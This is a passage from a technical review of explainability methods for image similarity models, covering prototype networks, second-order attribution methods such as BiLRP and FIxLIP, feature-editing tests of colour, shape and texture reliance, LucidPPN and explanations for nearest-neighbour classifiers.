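These figures and those of Xu-Darme and colleagues are less contradictory than they seem, because they measure different things. If half of a prototype's marked area lies on a wing and half on the sky beside it, the later measure records 50 percent background, while the earlier one counts the prototype as on the bird. Meinert and colleagues suggest that some prototypes follow the bird's outline, which would produce this kind of difference. The models also differ, and none of the later ones is ProtoTree.

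The numbers are rough. Across the four runs, the standard deviation for cropped photographs was 27 points for ProtoPool and 15 for ProtoPNet. The researchers didn't use each model's best training settings, and they gave PIP-Net a 7-by-7 grid, much coarser than the one it was designed for. Schlinge and colleagues used the same grid and found PIP-Net about 8 percent less accurate than in the original experiments, so its prototypes may have been worse too.

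Chen and colleagues had already noticed that some of ProtoPNet's prototypes matched the background and proposed removing them after training. When Schlinge and colleagues tried this on birds, they removed about 108 of 2,000 prototypes, but the amount of background in the remaining explanations hardly changed. Accuracy fell from 70.2 to 69.1 percent, which suggests that the model had been using at least some of the removed prototypes.

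A prototype on the background can still be a good explanation. If a model recognises pelicans partly by the water, a box around the water is faithful, and a developer needs to see it. The fault is then in the model, and a method that always drew its boxes on the bird would hide that fault.

### Limiting what the network receives

ProtoMask, the model that Meinert and colleagues propose, avoids the problem of distant pixels by cropping the photograph before the network processes it. A separate segmentation model, such as SAM 2, divides the photograph into regions. ProtoMask cuts out a rectangle around each region, enlarges it and passes it through the network on its own. For birds, this gives up to 11 inputs per photograph, each with a single embedding. The model then compares the embeddings with its prototypes much as ProtoPNet does. Nothing outside the rectangle can affect a match, so the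 reader knows which part of the photograph could have affected it without having to trust a heat map.

With SAM 2, ProtoMask classified 73.0 percent of the birds correctly without using the dataset's boxes to crop the photographs, more than any of the other three models did on uncropped photographs. About 30 percent of the area marked by relevance propagation lay outside the bird, compared with 55 to 77 percent for the other models. Some background remains because the corners of each rectangle include whatever surrounds the region.

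The drawback is that ProtoMask's regions are large. They covered an average of 43 percent of the bird, twice as much as ProtoPNet's on uncropped photographs. Its prototypes also seldom matched the same body part from one photograph to the next. ProtoMask scored 6 percent on a measure of this consistency, compared with 64 percent for ProtoPNet. Meinert and colleagues blame the segmentation, which might isolate the head in one photograph and the whole bird in another. Among photographs of the same species, a given region recurred only about 9 percent of the time. A reader can be sure that the sky outside the rectangle had no effect, but the rectangle may contain the head, a wing and the belly, each with its own colour and pattern.

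### What a correct box leaves open

A better map could settle whether the grass or the text mattered in the horse photograph, because they were in different places, but the colour and shape of a pelican's beak are in the same place. A heat map assigns a single number to each pixel, which doesn't record whether the pixel mattered for being orange, for lying on a long straight edge or for being part of a smooth surface. A sharper map doesn't help, because even if it highlights only the outline of the beak, the model could have relied on the beak's shape or on the contrast where orange meets blue.

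Xu-Darme and colleagues similarly note that showing a model uses the bird doesn't show that it uses anything about the bird that a person would understand. In their own results, some matches remained unintelligible to them even with more faithful maps. Schlinge and colleagues could often guess what a prototype stood for from one photograph, but the matching training image then suggested something else.

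One pelican classifier could rely on the beak's orange color and another on its length, and both could draw the same accurate boxes around the beak in the input and in the training image.

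## Matching regions across the two images

Heat maps that highlight a pelican's beak and wing in both the input and the training image don't show which regions the model matched. The reader will assume that beak matches beak and wing matches wing, but the maps could look the same if the model had matched the beak with the wing. Second-order attribution removes this ambiguity by dividing the similarity score among pairs of regions, one from each image.

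### Why one map per image is not enough

Suppose a latent space has two axes, one for red and one for stripes. Image A has a red region on the left, with the embedding (1, 0), and a striped region on the right, with the embedding (0, 1). Image B has the same two regions with their sides swapped. The model adds up the region embeddings in each image, which gives (1, 1) for both, and takes the dot product of the two sums. The score is 1 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 2.

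To draw a heat map on A, we can multiply each of its regions by B's sum. The red region gets (1, 0) · (1, 1) = 1, and the striped region also gets 1. B's regions get 1 each in the same way. Both maps are correct, and each adds up to 2, but the reader learns only that every region mattered. Multiplying each region of A by each region of B reveals more:

| | B, left (striped) | B, right (red) |
|---|---|---|
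| A, left (red) | 0 | 1 |
| A, right (striped) | 1 | 0 |

The two red regions matched each other, as did the two striped regions, and the other two pairs contributed nothing. The table's rows add up to A's heat map and its columns to B's, so anyone who has the table can work out both maps, but they can't recover the table from the maps. For example, if all four regions were half red and half striped, each with the embedding (0.5, 0.5), the score and both maps would stay the same, but every pair would contribute 0.5.

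A region's importance also depends on the other image. If both of B's regions were red, B's sum would be (2, 0) and the score would still be 2. But A's red region would have an importance of 2 and its striped region 0, although A hasn't changed.

First-order attribution gives a value to each region, and second-order attribution gives one to each pair of regions. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) defines second-order attribution as applying an attribution method twice, much as a second derivative is the derivative of a derivative. First-order values can be recovered from second-order ones, here by adding up each row.

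A heat map can take the other image into account and still not show which regions match. *Towards Visually Explaining Similarity Models* (Zheng, Karanam and colleagues, 2020) describes a method that draws one map on each image. For two images of the same class, it gives each position in the embedding the weight 1 − |*aₖ* − *bₖ*|, where *aₖ* and *bₖ* are the two images' values at that position. Positions with closer values therefore get more weight. Values of 0.80 and 0.78, for example, give a weight of 0.98. The method then computes a weighted sum of each embedding and uses the gradient of that sum to draw the map. In the red-and-striped case the two embeddings are identical, so both weights are 1 and all four regions again get the same value.

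Zheng and colleagues judged the maps by eye and measured only how useful they were for other tasks. When they used the maps in training, the share of bird photographs whose nearest neighbour was of the same species rose from 66.4 to 68.3 percent for one type of model. They also used the maps as a starting point for outlining an object in one photograph, given another photograph of the same kind of object. This worked about as well as methods designed for that task, so the maps must often mark the right object, but the result doesn't show which parts of the two objects match.

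### Dividing a dot product among pairs

The same calculation works for any model that adds up the cells of its last grid before it compares two images. If *uᵢ* are the embeddings of A's cells and *vⱼ* those of B's, the score is

(Σᵢ *uᵢ*) · (Σⱼ *vⱼ*) = Σᵢ Σⱼ *uᵢ* · *vⱼ*,

so the pair (*i*, *j*) contributes exactly *uᵢ* · *vⱼ*. Two 7-by-7 grids have 49 × 49 = 2,401 such pairs. Cosine similarity divides every contribution by the lengths of the two embeddings, which turns each 1 in the table above into 0.5 and the score into 1. Squared Euclidean distance equals ‖*a*‖² + ‖*b*‖² − 2 *a* · *b*. Its first two terms depend on one image each, so only the last term can be divided among pairs in this way.

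*Visualizing Deep Similarity Networks* (2019) presents an early method that assigns the entire similarity score to image regions. Some earlier work had shown only the few largest components of the score, but these did not account for most of the similarity.

Each cell of the last grid can depend on distant pixels, so dividing the score among pixels means working back through the network. This would be easy if the network only multiplied its input by a matrix *W*. Pixel *i* of one image and pixel *j* of the other would then contribute (*Wᵢ* · *Wⱼ*) *xᵢ* *x*′*ⱼ* to the score, where *Wᵢ* is the *i*-th column of the matrix. Real networks are nonlinear, so a method needs a rule for dividing the effect of each layer.

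### BiLRP

*Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduced BiLRP, a method that extends relevance propagation from single images to pairs.

1. Compute the embeddings of both images, each a list of *h* numbers.
2. Take one position in the embedding. Use relevance propagation to divide A's number in that position among A's pixels, and B's number among B's pixels.
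3. Multiply every value on A's map by every value on B's map to get a table of pairs for that position.
4. Repeat this for all *h* positions and add up the tables.

In the small case, the first position stands for red. Its map is (1, 0) on A and (0, 1) on B, so its table has a single 1, which pairs A's left region with B's right region. The second position supplies the 1 for the stripes.

Eberle and colleagues prove that the pair scores add up exactly to the similarity score if the network consists of rectified linear units without bias terms (constants that a unit adds to its input). Most networks have bias terms, so the sum may differ from the similarity score.

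The method needs 2*h* runs of relevance propagation. This takes far less computation than tracking every pair of units in every layer, which would give the same result, but it can still be a lot. Eberle and colleagues applied BiLRP to VGG-16, an established image classifier, and compared images using its entire last grid. For images of 128 by 128 pixels, that grid has 4 × 4 cells with 512 numbers each, or 8,192 in total, so each pair of images would need 16,384 runs. They used a random projection to compress the 8,192 numbers to 100, which reduced the work to 200 runs. The explanation then applies to the compressed embeddings, whose dot product only approximates the original one.

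To test BiLRP against a known answer, the researchers wrote a program that counts the matches between two sequences of six digits. They trained a small network to reproduce its counts almost perfectly, so they could work out the correct table of digit pairs from the program. BiLRP's tables were closer to the correct ones than those of three simpler methods. The best of the three, which multiplies second derivatives by the inputs, gave some pairs spurious negative scores. A BiLRP setting that favours positive contributions considerably reduced this problem.

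Nobody knows the correct table for two photographs, so the evidence for photographs is less direct. When Eberle and colleagues compared faces at VGG-16's last layer, BiLRP attributed the similarity mainly to the eyes or nose, while at a middle layer it attributed the similarity to more of the face. These explanations led them to suspect that the last layer had lost details needed to tell people apart, so they trained simple classifiers on the output of each layer. As they expected, accuracy was higher with the middle layer than with the last, at 62 versus 19 percent on one collection of faces and 92 versus 75 percent on another.

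BiLRP also found matches that people would not expect. VGG-16 matched a horse's muzzle with a sheep's head in one pair of photographs. In another pair, the similarity came from a small white calf on the right of the first photograph, rather than from the large animal in each, which had seemed to be the source. In a video of a footballer taking a corner kick, a sizable part of the similarity between nearby frames came from the corner flag behind the player.

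### Integrated Jacobians

*Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions* (Moeller, Tilli and colleagues, 2024) uses derivatives instead of relevance propagation. The method works for any differentiable model that encodes its two inputs separately. The paper applies it to CLIP models, which place images and captions in the same latent space.

The method compares each input with an uninformative reference, such as a black image or a caption made of padding. If *f*(*a*, *b*) is the similarity of the inputs *a* and *b*, and *r* and *q* are their references, the method divides up

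*f*(*a*, *b*) − *f*(*r*, *b*) − *f*(*a*, *q*) + *f*(*r*, *q*).

Suppose a photograph and its caption have a similarity of 0.80. The black reference image scores 0.05 with the caption, the photograph scores 0.03 with the blank reference caption, and the two references score 0.02 with each other. The amount to divide among the pairs is 0.80 − 0.05 − 0.03 + 0.02 = 0.74.

To divide it, the method moves from each reference to the actual input in 50 equal steps. At every step it computes how much each number in the embedding changes with each input feature, then averages the results over the steps. These averages are the integrated Jacobians. If *Jₖᵢ* is the average for the embedding's *k*-th number and feature *i* of *a*, and *Kₖⱼ* is the equivalent for feature *j* of *b*, the pair (*i*, *j*) gets

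(*aᵢ* − *rᵢ*) (Σₖ *Jₖᵢ* *Kₖⱼ*) (*bⱼ* − *qⱼ*).

This method has the same form as BiLRP. Both methods divide each number in an embedding among the features of one input, multiply the results for the two inputs, and add up the products over all positions. They differ only in how they divide each number among the features.

The pair scores add up to the four-term expression, apart from a small error caused by the finite number of steps. They add up to the similarity score itself only if the three terms with references are close to zero. This is plausible when the references are a black image and a blank caption. It can't be true when two images are compared by cosine similarity and both references are the same black image, because the term comparing the references is then 1.

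Tracing the score back to the pixels this way takes a lot of computation, so Moeller and colleagues stop at the second-to-last hidden layer. In a transformer, each patch's embedding at that layer already contains information from other patches, so it doesn't correspond strictly to one place in the photograph.

They measured their method only on images paired with captions. For pairs of images, they show only examples, in which selecting an object in one image produces a heat map on the other. Their main test used about 3,500 captioned photographs from COCO, a collection in which objects are marked with boxes. For each object named in a caption, they checked whether the patch with the highest score for that word lay inside the object's box. With OpenAI's original CLIP, it did in 79.0 percent of cases, compared with 54.6 percent for Interaction-CAM, a single-step simplification of the method.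 The full method's figure rose to 82.9 percent after further training of CLIP on COCO, so the test measures the quality of the model as well as the explanation.

Pair scores can also be negative. When a photograph and its caption both contained two different objects, the score between one object's name and the other object's box was negative in 65.6 percent of cases. A first-order map would add this negative score to the positive one for the correct name, which would hide the mismatch.

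### Weighted Banzhaf interactions

Baniecki, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Similarity in Vision–Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions*, treat the model as a black box. Their method, FIxLIP, hides parts of the image and caption and observes how the score changes:

1. Keep each image patch and each word with probability *p*, and hide the rest.
2. Compute the similarity of what remains, and repeat this with many random selections.
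3. Fit a formula that predicts each similarity score by adding up a constant, a value for each visible patch or word, and a value for each visible pair.

The pair values are called weighted Banzhaf interactions, after a measure from game theory. They include pairs within the image and within the caption, which the other two methods leave out. When nothing is hidden, all the values add up to a number close to the similarity score, and how close depends on how well the formula fits. The method uses *p* = 0.7 to favour selections that leave most of the input visible, because a model may behave oddly when it receives only a few scattered patches.

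In the red-and-striped case, if hiding a region replaces its embedding with (0, 0), the formula fits exactly with the pair values in the table and zeros for everything else. To convert the pair values into a heat map, FIxLIP adds *p* times the sum of each region's pair values to the region's own value, because a region's partner is visible only with probability *p*. With *p* = 0.5, each of the four regions gets 0.5, and these add up to the score of 2.

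The number of pairs grows quickly with the number of patches and words. An image of 196 patches and a caption of 30 words or word fragments have 25,425 pairs, so Baniecki and colleagues may restrict the calculation to the 72 patches and words that seem most important, which leaves 2,556 pairs. Each explanation in their experiments used about two million similarity scores. Since the model encodes images and captions separately, pairing each of 2,048 partly hidden images with each of 1,024 partly hidden captions would produce that many. This shortcut made the whole procedure about five times faster, but it is still much slower than an ordinary heat map, which takes about a second.

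Again, the tests cover only images and captions. In one test, Baniecki and colleagues combined four photographs into one picture and wrote captions that named one to four of the objects. They measured how much of the explanation linked each word correctly, with positive scores for patches showing the named object and negative scores for the other patches. The table shows averages over 500 inputs. Grad-ECLIP and Shapley values are first-order methods.

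| Method | 1 object named | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ECLIP | 0.68 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Shapley values | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.37 |
| Integrated Jacobians | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| FIxLIP, *p* = 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

A heat map that marks all four objects equally puts a quarter of its weight on the right object for each word, so it would score 0.25 even if it marked the objects perfectly. The low scores in the last column therefore reflect the format more than the quality of the maps.

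The results of the two second-order methods differed more in another test, which removed image patches and words together. FIxLIP was much better at predicting which parts could be removed without lowering the score. Baniecki and colleagues think integrated Jacobians did poorly because they leave out the effects of single patches and of pairs within one input. Moeller and colleagues had found integrated Jacobians, their own method, best at ranking image patches, but they left the caption intact when they removed patches, and they didn't compare the method with FIxLIP. A method can therefore be good at showing which regions match but worse at predicting what happens when several of them are removed.

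### Showing the matches to people

In *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022) ran a user study to test whether seeing the matches between pairs of images helps. They built two classifiers that compare patches directly. Each takes the 50 training images nearest to the input, reranks them by the similarity of five pairs of patches, and picks the most common class among the top 20. Because the classifiers use these pairs to choose the class, the pairs don't need to be reconstructed afterwards.

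Participants saw a photograph, the model's label and up to five training images, and judged whether the label was right. Some also saw boxes that linked the five pairs of patches. Each group had about 60 people. On birds, the boxes raised participants' accuracy from 65.7 to 69.7 percent for one classifier and from 64.1 to 67.6 percent for the other, and both differences were significant. On ImageNet, whose classes are more familiar, the boxes made no significant difference.

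People who saw the boxes were more sceptical of the labels. With the classifier for which their accuracy reached 69.7 percent, they rejected 53.5 percent of the wrong bird labels, compared with 41.2 percent for people who saw an ordinary classifier's labels without any explanation. They also rejected more of the correct ones. Boxes that only made people trust the model more would have left accuracy about the same, because half of the labels were wrong. No group saw boxes that linked random patches, so the gain in accuracy may come partly from drawing attention to details rather than from the matching itself.

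*Pairwise Matching of Intermediate Representations for Fine-grained Explainability* (Shrack, Haucke and colleagues, 2025) presents PAIR-X, a method for people who identify individual animals in photographs. PAIR-X takes the two images' grids from a middle layer of the network and links a cell in one to a cell in the other if each is the other's closest match. It keeps the 20 links with the highest relevance and colours the pixels behind the strongest ones. A link's relevance is the product of two first-order values, so the relevances don't add up to the similarity score, as they do for BiLRP's pairs. A typical explanation takes four seconds on one graphics processor. Three giraffe experts all found PAIR-X more helpful than an ordinary heat map.

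PAIR-X suits giraffes because each animal has its own pattern of spots, and a person can check whether two linked spots look the same. It is less useful for dogs. Shrack and colleagues measured how well the links distinguished correct from incorrect pairs of photographs that had the same similarity score. The separation was 0.57 for giraffes and −0.01 for dogs, where 0 means no separation. PAIR-X links eyes with eyes and noses with noses even when the photographs show two different dogs, which can make a wrong match look convincing.

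### What the matched regions have in common

A table of pairs shows which regions match, but not in what respect. The table for the small case would be the same if the two axes stood for roundness and fur. BiLRP computes a separate table for each position in the embedding and then adds the tables up, but a reader would still need to know what each position stands for.

A match can still hint at which property the model used, especially when the match is unexpected. If a model matches one pelican's orange beak with another pelican's orange feet, the reason is much more likely to be colour than shape. A match between two beaks could be due to either. In one of Baniecki and colleagues' examples, the strongest pair was the word "doll" in the caption and an image patch containing the word "dollar". This suggests that CLIP matched the letters rather than the toy, though one would have to change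 the writing in the image to be sure.

Other properties involve more than one pair of regions. Shrack and colleagues suggest that the spacing between the eyes and nose may distinguish two similar dogs. Comparing that spacing in two photographs requires at least two regions from each, but a second-order table has only separate entries for eye with eye and nose with nose.

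## Testing colour, shape and texture separately

Editing a photograph can separate the colour, shape and texture of a pelican's beak, which marking the region can't do. Nauta and colleagues, who devised the pelican example, used this idea to build an automatic method that gives each ProtoPNet match five numbers, indicating how much the match depends on hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture.

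### Five edits to a photograph

Nauta and colleagues took most of these features from research on the visual properties people notice in charts. They added texture because it helps people recognise natural objects. They left out size, position and angle because they considered networks of this kind insensitive to them. The method makes five edited copies of a photograph:

| Feature | Edit |
|---|---|
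| Hue | Change the hue of every pixel, so that a blue bird becomes purple, for example |
| Saturation | Average the photograph with its greyscale version |
| Contrast | Average every pixel with the photograph's mean grey value |
| Shape | Shift the pixels along a sine wave in both directions, which makes outlines wavy |
| Texture | Apply a denoising filter, which smooths fine detail but largely keeps outlines |

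It then computes two similarity scores for the prototype, *g* for a patch of the original photograph and *g*′ for the same patch of an edited copy. The difference, *g* − *g*′, is the local importance of the edited feature. A large positive value means the match depended on the feature, and a value near zero means it hardly did. A negative value means the edit made the patch more similar to the prototype.

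For the two pelican patches, hue had an importance of 2.25 and shape only 1.01. ProtoPNet gives a prototype a weight of about 1 for its own class, so the hue edit lowered the pelican class's score by about 2.25 points. The match therefore seems to depend more on the orange of the beak than on its shape. The hue edit can't show whether the white of the neck mattered, because a white pixel stays white whatever hue value it gets.

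Local importance applies to one photograph. To describe a prototype in general, Nauta and colleagues average over all the training photographs, but a plain average would be misleading because most of them don't contain the prototype's part. They therefore weight each photograph *k* by its original similarity to the prototype:

global importance = Σₖ (*gₖ* − *g*′*ₖ*) *gₖ* / Σₖ *gₖ*.

Suppose a prototype scores 4 on the 30 training photographs of its own species and 0.1 on the other 5,964. An edit lowers the score by 2 on the 30 photographs and has no effect on the rest. The plain average drop is 0.01 and the weighted average drop is 0.34. Even with weighting, the thousands of irrelevant photographs keep the average far below 2, so global values aren't comparable with local ones.

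### Prototypes that mislead

The method is most useful when the picture of a prototype suggests the wrong feature. In one case, ProtoPNet matched a photograph of a waterthrush, a brown bird with a streaked breast, to a prototype patch from a spotted catbird, which is green. The match depended mainly on texture, and hue was unimportant. Nauta and colleagues checked this by looking at the test photographs of other species that scored highest with the catbird prototype. These photographs shared a pattern of dots that stood out from their background, not the colour green.

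Another prototype shows webbed feet but responds to red rather than to the shape of the feet. A third seems to show a red eye but responds to the stripes around it. In both cases, someone who saw only the patches would probably mispredict the model's behaviour. For example, a change in lighting could weaken the match with the feet even if their shape stayed clear.

The five numbers show only that hue or texture mattered, so a person has to work out from the picture that the hue was red, say, or that the texture was stripes. This is easy if the patch has one conspicuous colour, but harder if it has several.

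### Overlapping edits

Nauta and colleagues assume that each edit changes only one feature, although they acknowledge that denoising may slightly affect shape as well as texture. The colour edits overlap too. An orange pixel might have red, green and blue values of 255, 165 and 0. A contrast edit that averages it with a mean grey of 128 gives about (192, 147, 64), and a saturation edit that averages it with its own greyscale value of 173 gives about (214, 169, 87). Both edits shrink the gap between the highest and lowest values from 255 to about 128, so they dull the orange equally. If a match depended on vivid colour, contrast would therefore look important too.

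Changing the hue can also change the brightness. Moving the orange pixel's hue halfway round the colour circle turns it into the blue (0, 90, 255) and lowers its greyscale value, which approximates the brightness people see, from 173 to 82. A prototype that responded only to the beak's brightness could then seem to depend on hue.

The edits also change the whole photograph. The tests with noise outside the marked region showed that a patch's embedding can depend on distant pixels, so some of the 2.25 for the pelican's hue may come from the changed colour of the background.

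Even with perfectly separate edits, the importance values would not be shares of the similarity score, because ProtoPNet's score is a logarithm. Suppose a patch has a squared distance of 0.02 from a prototype, and that changing its hue and changing its texture each add 0.1. With ε = 0.0001, either edit alone lowers the score by about 1.69, but both together lower it by only 2.21. If the patch started at a squared distance of 1, adding 0.1 would lower the score by only 0.05. A feature can therefore seem far more important in a close match than in a distant one, even when the edit adds the same amount to the squared distance.

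### Making the edits equally strong

A drastic change of hue would have more effect than a barely visible change of shape, so Nauta and colleagues adjusted the edits until each moved the photographs' embeddings by about the same distance, 0.0002. This is a reasonable way to compare prototypes within one model, but it can't show which feature the model relies on most overall. If a model almost ignored hue, the hue edit would have to be extremely strong to move the embeddings as far as the other edits did, and hue would then look about as important as shape. The pelican's values of 2.25 and 1.01 suggest that this match is unusually sensitive to hue.

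For all five features, the median global importance across the prototypes was close to zero. Nauta and colleagues took this as a sign that the edits were similarly strong and that ProtoPNet used all the features to a similar degree, but the result would have been the same if all the edits were too weak. The variation between prototypes is more informative. It was larger for hue and shape than for the other three features, which suggests that some prototypes depend heavily on hue or shape.

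### Checking the method without a known answer

Nobody knows the true reasons for ProtoPNet's matches, so Nauta and colleagues couldn't check the importance values directly. They judged many of them by eye and also tested whether similar prototypes had similar explanations. Of the model's 9,000 pairs of prototypes from the same class, 194 were very close in latent space. The average distance between the two prototypes' sets of five global importance values was 0.013 for these close pairs, compared with 0.119 for all pairs.

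This shows that the model has redundant prototypes, but it gives little evidence of whether the explanations are right. Two prototypes that nearly coincide are almost equally far from any patch, edited or not, so their scores will usually change by similar amounts even if the edits don't isolate the intended features.

Nauta and colleagues also misinterpreted one of their statistical tests. They used Welch's *t*-test, which tests the hypothesis that two averages are equal, and took a tiny *p*-value as support for equality. They reported it as below 3.5⁻¹¹, which is about one in a million, though they may have meant 3.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Either value is strong evidence against equality.

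The two averages could still be close enough for practical purposes, because with enough data even a trivial difference gives a tiny *p*-value. For example, if two sets of 2,000 values average 0.10 and 0.11, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, the *p*-value is below one in a billion. To argue that two averages are practically equal, researchers have to decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then show that the actual difference is smaller.

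A better test would use a model whose correct hue importance is known. A ProtoPNet trained and run on greyscale versions of photographs can't use hue, so any hue importance above zero would be an error. The hue edit would probably fail this test because it also changes brightness, which greyscale images preserve.

### Later tests of feature reliance

Researchers have since improved such edits, though mainly to study the accuracy of whole classifiers. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) uses two edits for each feature. For example, to disrupt shape, it cuts the photograph into square patches and either shuffles them or rotates each one in place. To disrupt colour, it either removes the colour or swaps the colour channels. If two edits with different side effects lead to the same conclusion, the side effects are less likely to explain it. The study also measures how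 much texture and shape information the edits removed or preserved in 800 photographs, a check that Nauta and colleagues' method lacked.

In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested networks on images that combined the shape of one category with the texture of another, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. The networks mostly classified the images by texture, while people mostly classified them by shape. Many researchers concluded that networks rely on texture, and Nauta and colleagues cite the result as one reason people may misread a prototype.

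*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) argues that conflicts between shape and texture show which feature prevails, but not how much ordinary recognition depends on each. A network that gave texture a weight of 0.6 and shape 0.4 would choose the texture's category in every conflict, although shape contributes 40 percent of the evidence in ordinary photographs. Removing one feature at a time, as Nauta and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

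The 2026 study also calibrates the strength of its edits by how separable the categories remain, so equally strong edits should remove similar amounts of useful information. Nauta and colleagues' calibration only ensures that edits disturb one particular model equally. Measuring how the 2026 study's edits change a prototype's similarity score, instead of a classifier's accuracy, would be a more careful version of the pelican test.

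### LucidPPN: a separate branch for colour

Instead of testing a finished model, one can design a model that processes colour separately. Pach, Lewandowska and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, object that an explanation such as "colour is important" leaves the reader wondering which colour. Their model, the Lucid Prototypical Parts Network, works as follows:

1. **Grey branch.** A convolutional network receives a greyscale copy of the photograph. For every prototype and every cell of a 28-by-28 grid, it computes a number between 0 and 1 for how well the shape and texture match.
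2. **Colour branch.** A much smaller network receives the photograph in colour but shrunk to 28 by 28 pixels. It processes each pixel on its own, so it can't detect outlines or patterns that extend over several pixels. It also gives every prototype a number between 0 and 1 in each cell.
3. **Product.** The model multiplies the two numbers in each cell and keeps the highest product for each prototype.
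4. **Class score.** Each class has one prototype for each part, such as the head or belly, and its score is the average over these prototypes.

If a bird's head scores 0.9 for shape and texture together and 0.8 for colour, the product is 0.72. If the colour score is only 0.2, the product drops to 0.18, and the reader can see that colour lowered it. The model classifies the photograph using this product, so the split between colour and everything else is faithful to the model's computation and doesn't have to be estimated by editing images.

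LucidPPN displays each prototype as five grey patches, a bar of the colours that go with the prototype, and five coloured patches. Pach and colleagues also measure how selective the colour branch is by giving it 125 evenly spaced colours and counting how many score below 0.5 for a prototype. If all but five do, the prototype has a colour sparsity of 96 percent.

The researchers make the prototypes comparable between species by using another network, PDiscoNet, which learns from class labels alone to divide objects into parts. One term in LucidPPN's training objective draws each prototype towards the same part in every class, so a reader can compare the heads of two species directly. Another term trains the grey branch to classify as well as it can without colour.

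The table shows accuracy on four image collections. The top two rows compare LucidPPN with PIP-Net, which aims to make each prototype stand for one thing. The bottom two rows come from a separate comparison and show what the colour branch adds.

| Model | Birds | Cars | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 84.3% | 88.2% | 80.8% | 91.8% |
| LucidPPN | 81.5% | 91.6% | 79.4% | 95.0% |
| Grey branch alone | 80.4% | 91.7% | 78.6% | 93.6% |
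| Both branches | 81.8% | 91.7% | 78.9% | 95.3% |

Colour improved accuracy by 1.4 points for birds and 1.7 for flowers, but not at all for cars, since the same model of car comes in many colours. The training objective encourages the grey branch to learn everything it can, and the colour branch adds only what is left, so a small gain doesn't mean that colour contains little information about birds. Both branches also receive information about brightness, so either could detect a species' black head. The division between them therefore doesn't show whether darkness mattered as a colour or as part of a pattern.

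### What happens when the hue changes

Pach and colleagues tested the models on bird images with randomly changed hues. Changing hue alone can also change a pixel's brightness, so they then rescaled each pixel's colour values to keep its brightness the same.

| Model | Original photographs | Changed hue |
|---|---|---|
| PIP-Net | 83.9% | 53.0% |
| LucidPPN | 81.9% | 71.7% |
| Grey branch alone | 80.3% | 80.3% |

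PIP-Net lost 30.9 percentage points and LucidPPN lost 10.2, about a third as much, though Pach and colleagues describe it as half. PIP-Net evidently relies heavily on hue, but a reader couldn't tell this from its prototypes, which look like ordinary patches of heads and wings. The grey branch's result is expected because its input stays the same when only the hue changes.

LucidPPN did worse on the recoloured birds than its grey branch did alone. It multiplies the colour and grey scores, so a wrong colour can cancel a good match in shape. The colour branch therefore helps a little when colours are normal but does considerable harm when they aren't. A user who saw a high grey score beside a low colour score could recognise this problem and might reasonably distrust the result.

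### Whether people understand the separated features

Sixty people took part in a user study, 30 for LucidPPN and 30 for PIP-Net. They answered ten questions about bird photographs that both models had classified correctly. For each question, participants saw the prototypes for a model's two most probable classes, without scores, and had to say which class the model had chosen. They were right 67.9 percent of the time with LucidPPN and 60.0 percent with PIP-Net (*p* = 0.044). Both results were significantly better than guessing.

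The difference is less than one extra correct answer per person. The *p*-value comes from a one-tailed test, and the reported averages and standard deviations imply a two-tailed value of about 0.09.

Even if the advantage is real, it may not come from separating colour, because LucidPPN's explanations also matched the same body parts across species and marked them on a drawing of a bird. A fairer comparison would include the drawing and the matched parts in both conditions and vary only whether colour was separated. As in the ProtoConcepts study, participants could also have succeeded by judging overall resemblance.

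LucidPPN can't separate shape from texture, because both are in the greyscale image. A high grey score for a pelican's beak could be due to its length or to its smooth surface. Pach and colleagues hope to separate the two in future, but they note that there is no general way to divide an image into all such features. Colour is easier to isolate because converting a photograph to greyscale removes hue and saturation, whereas no equally simple operation removes texture without changing shape.

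### Features that fix or flip a nearest-neighbour result

For a classifier that simply gives an input the label of its nearest example, one can determine exactly which features decided the label. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, point out that people often consider such classifiers self-explanatory because one can look at the neighbours. But if each neighbour has hundreds of features, looking at it doesn't reveal which ones matter. They study two kinds of explanation:

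- A **sufficient reason** is a set of the input's features that fixes the result: any other input with the same values for those features gets the same label.
- A **counterfactual explanation** is a changed version of the input that gets a different label, preferably with as small a change as possible.

Suppose a classifier knows four birds by three yes-or-no features and measures distance by counting the features that differ.

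| Training example | Long beak | Orange beak | White neck | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White pelican | yes | yes | yes | pelican |
| Brown pelican | yes | no | no | pelican |
| Swan | no | yes | yes | other |
| Crow | no | no | no | other |

A new bird has a long, orange beak and a white neck. Its nearest example, the white pelican, has all three features, so the example doesn't show which one mattered. The long beak is a sufficient reason for classifying the bird as a pelican, because every possible bird with a long beak is closer to one of the pelicans than to the swan or the crow. The orange beak and white neck together are not sufficient, since the swan has both. Shortening the beak gives a counterfactual explanation, because the new bird then matches the swan exactly.

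With one neighbour and this distance measure, it is easy to check whether a set of features is sufficient. For each training example whose label differs from the input's, one builds a hybrid that has the input's values for the chosen features and the training example's values for the rest. If any hybrid gets a different label from the input, the set isn't sufficient. Otherwise it is, because no other input with the same chosen values could come closer to changing the result. To find a smaller sufficient set, one can start with all the features and go through them one at a time, removing each if the remaining set is still sufficient. The final set has no unnecessary features, though a different order of removal might have led to a smaller one.

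Barceló and colleagues show how the difficulty depends on the distance measure and the number of neighbours. "Fast" in the table means that, for a fixed number of neighbours, computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. "Hard" means that no fast method exists unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false.

| Distance | Find the closest counterfactual | Check a set, one neighbour | Check a set, three or more neighbours | Find the smallest sufficient set |
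|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | fast | fast | fast | hard |
| Sum of absolute differences | hard | fast | hard | hard |
| Number of differing yes-or-no features | hard | fast | hard | hard |

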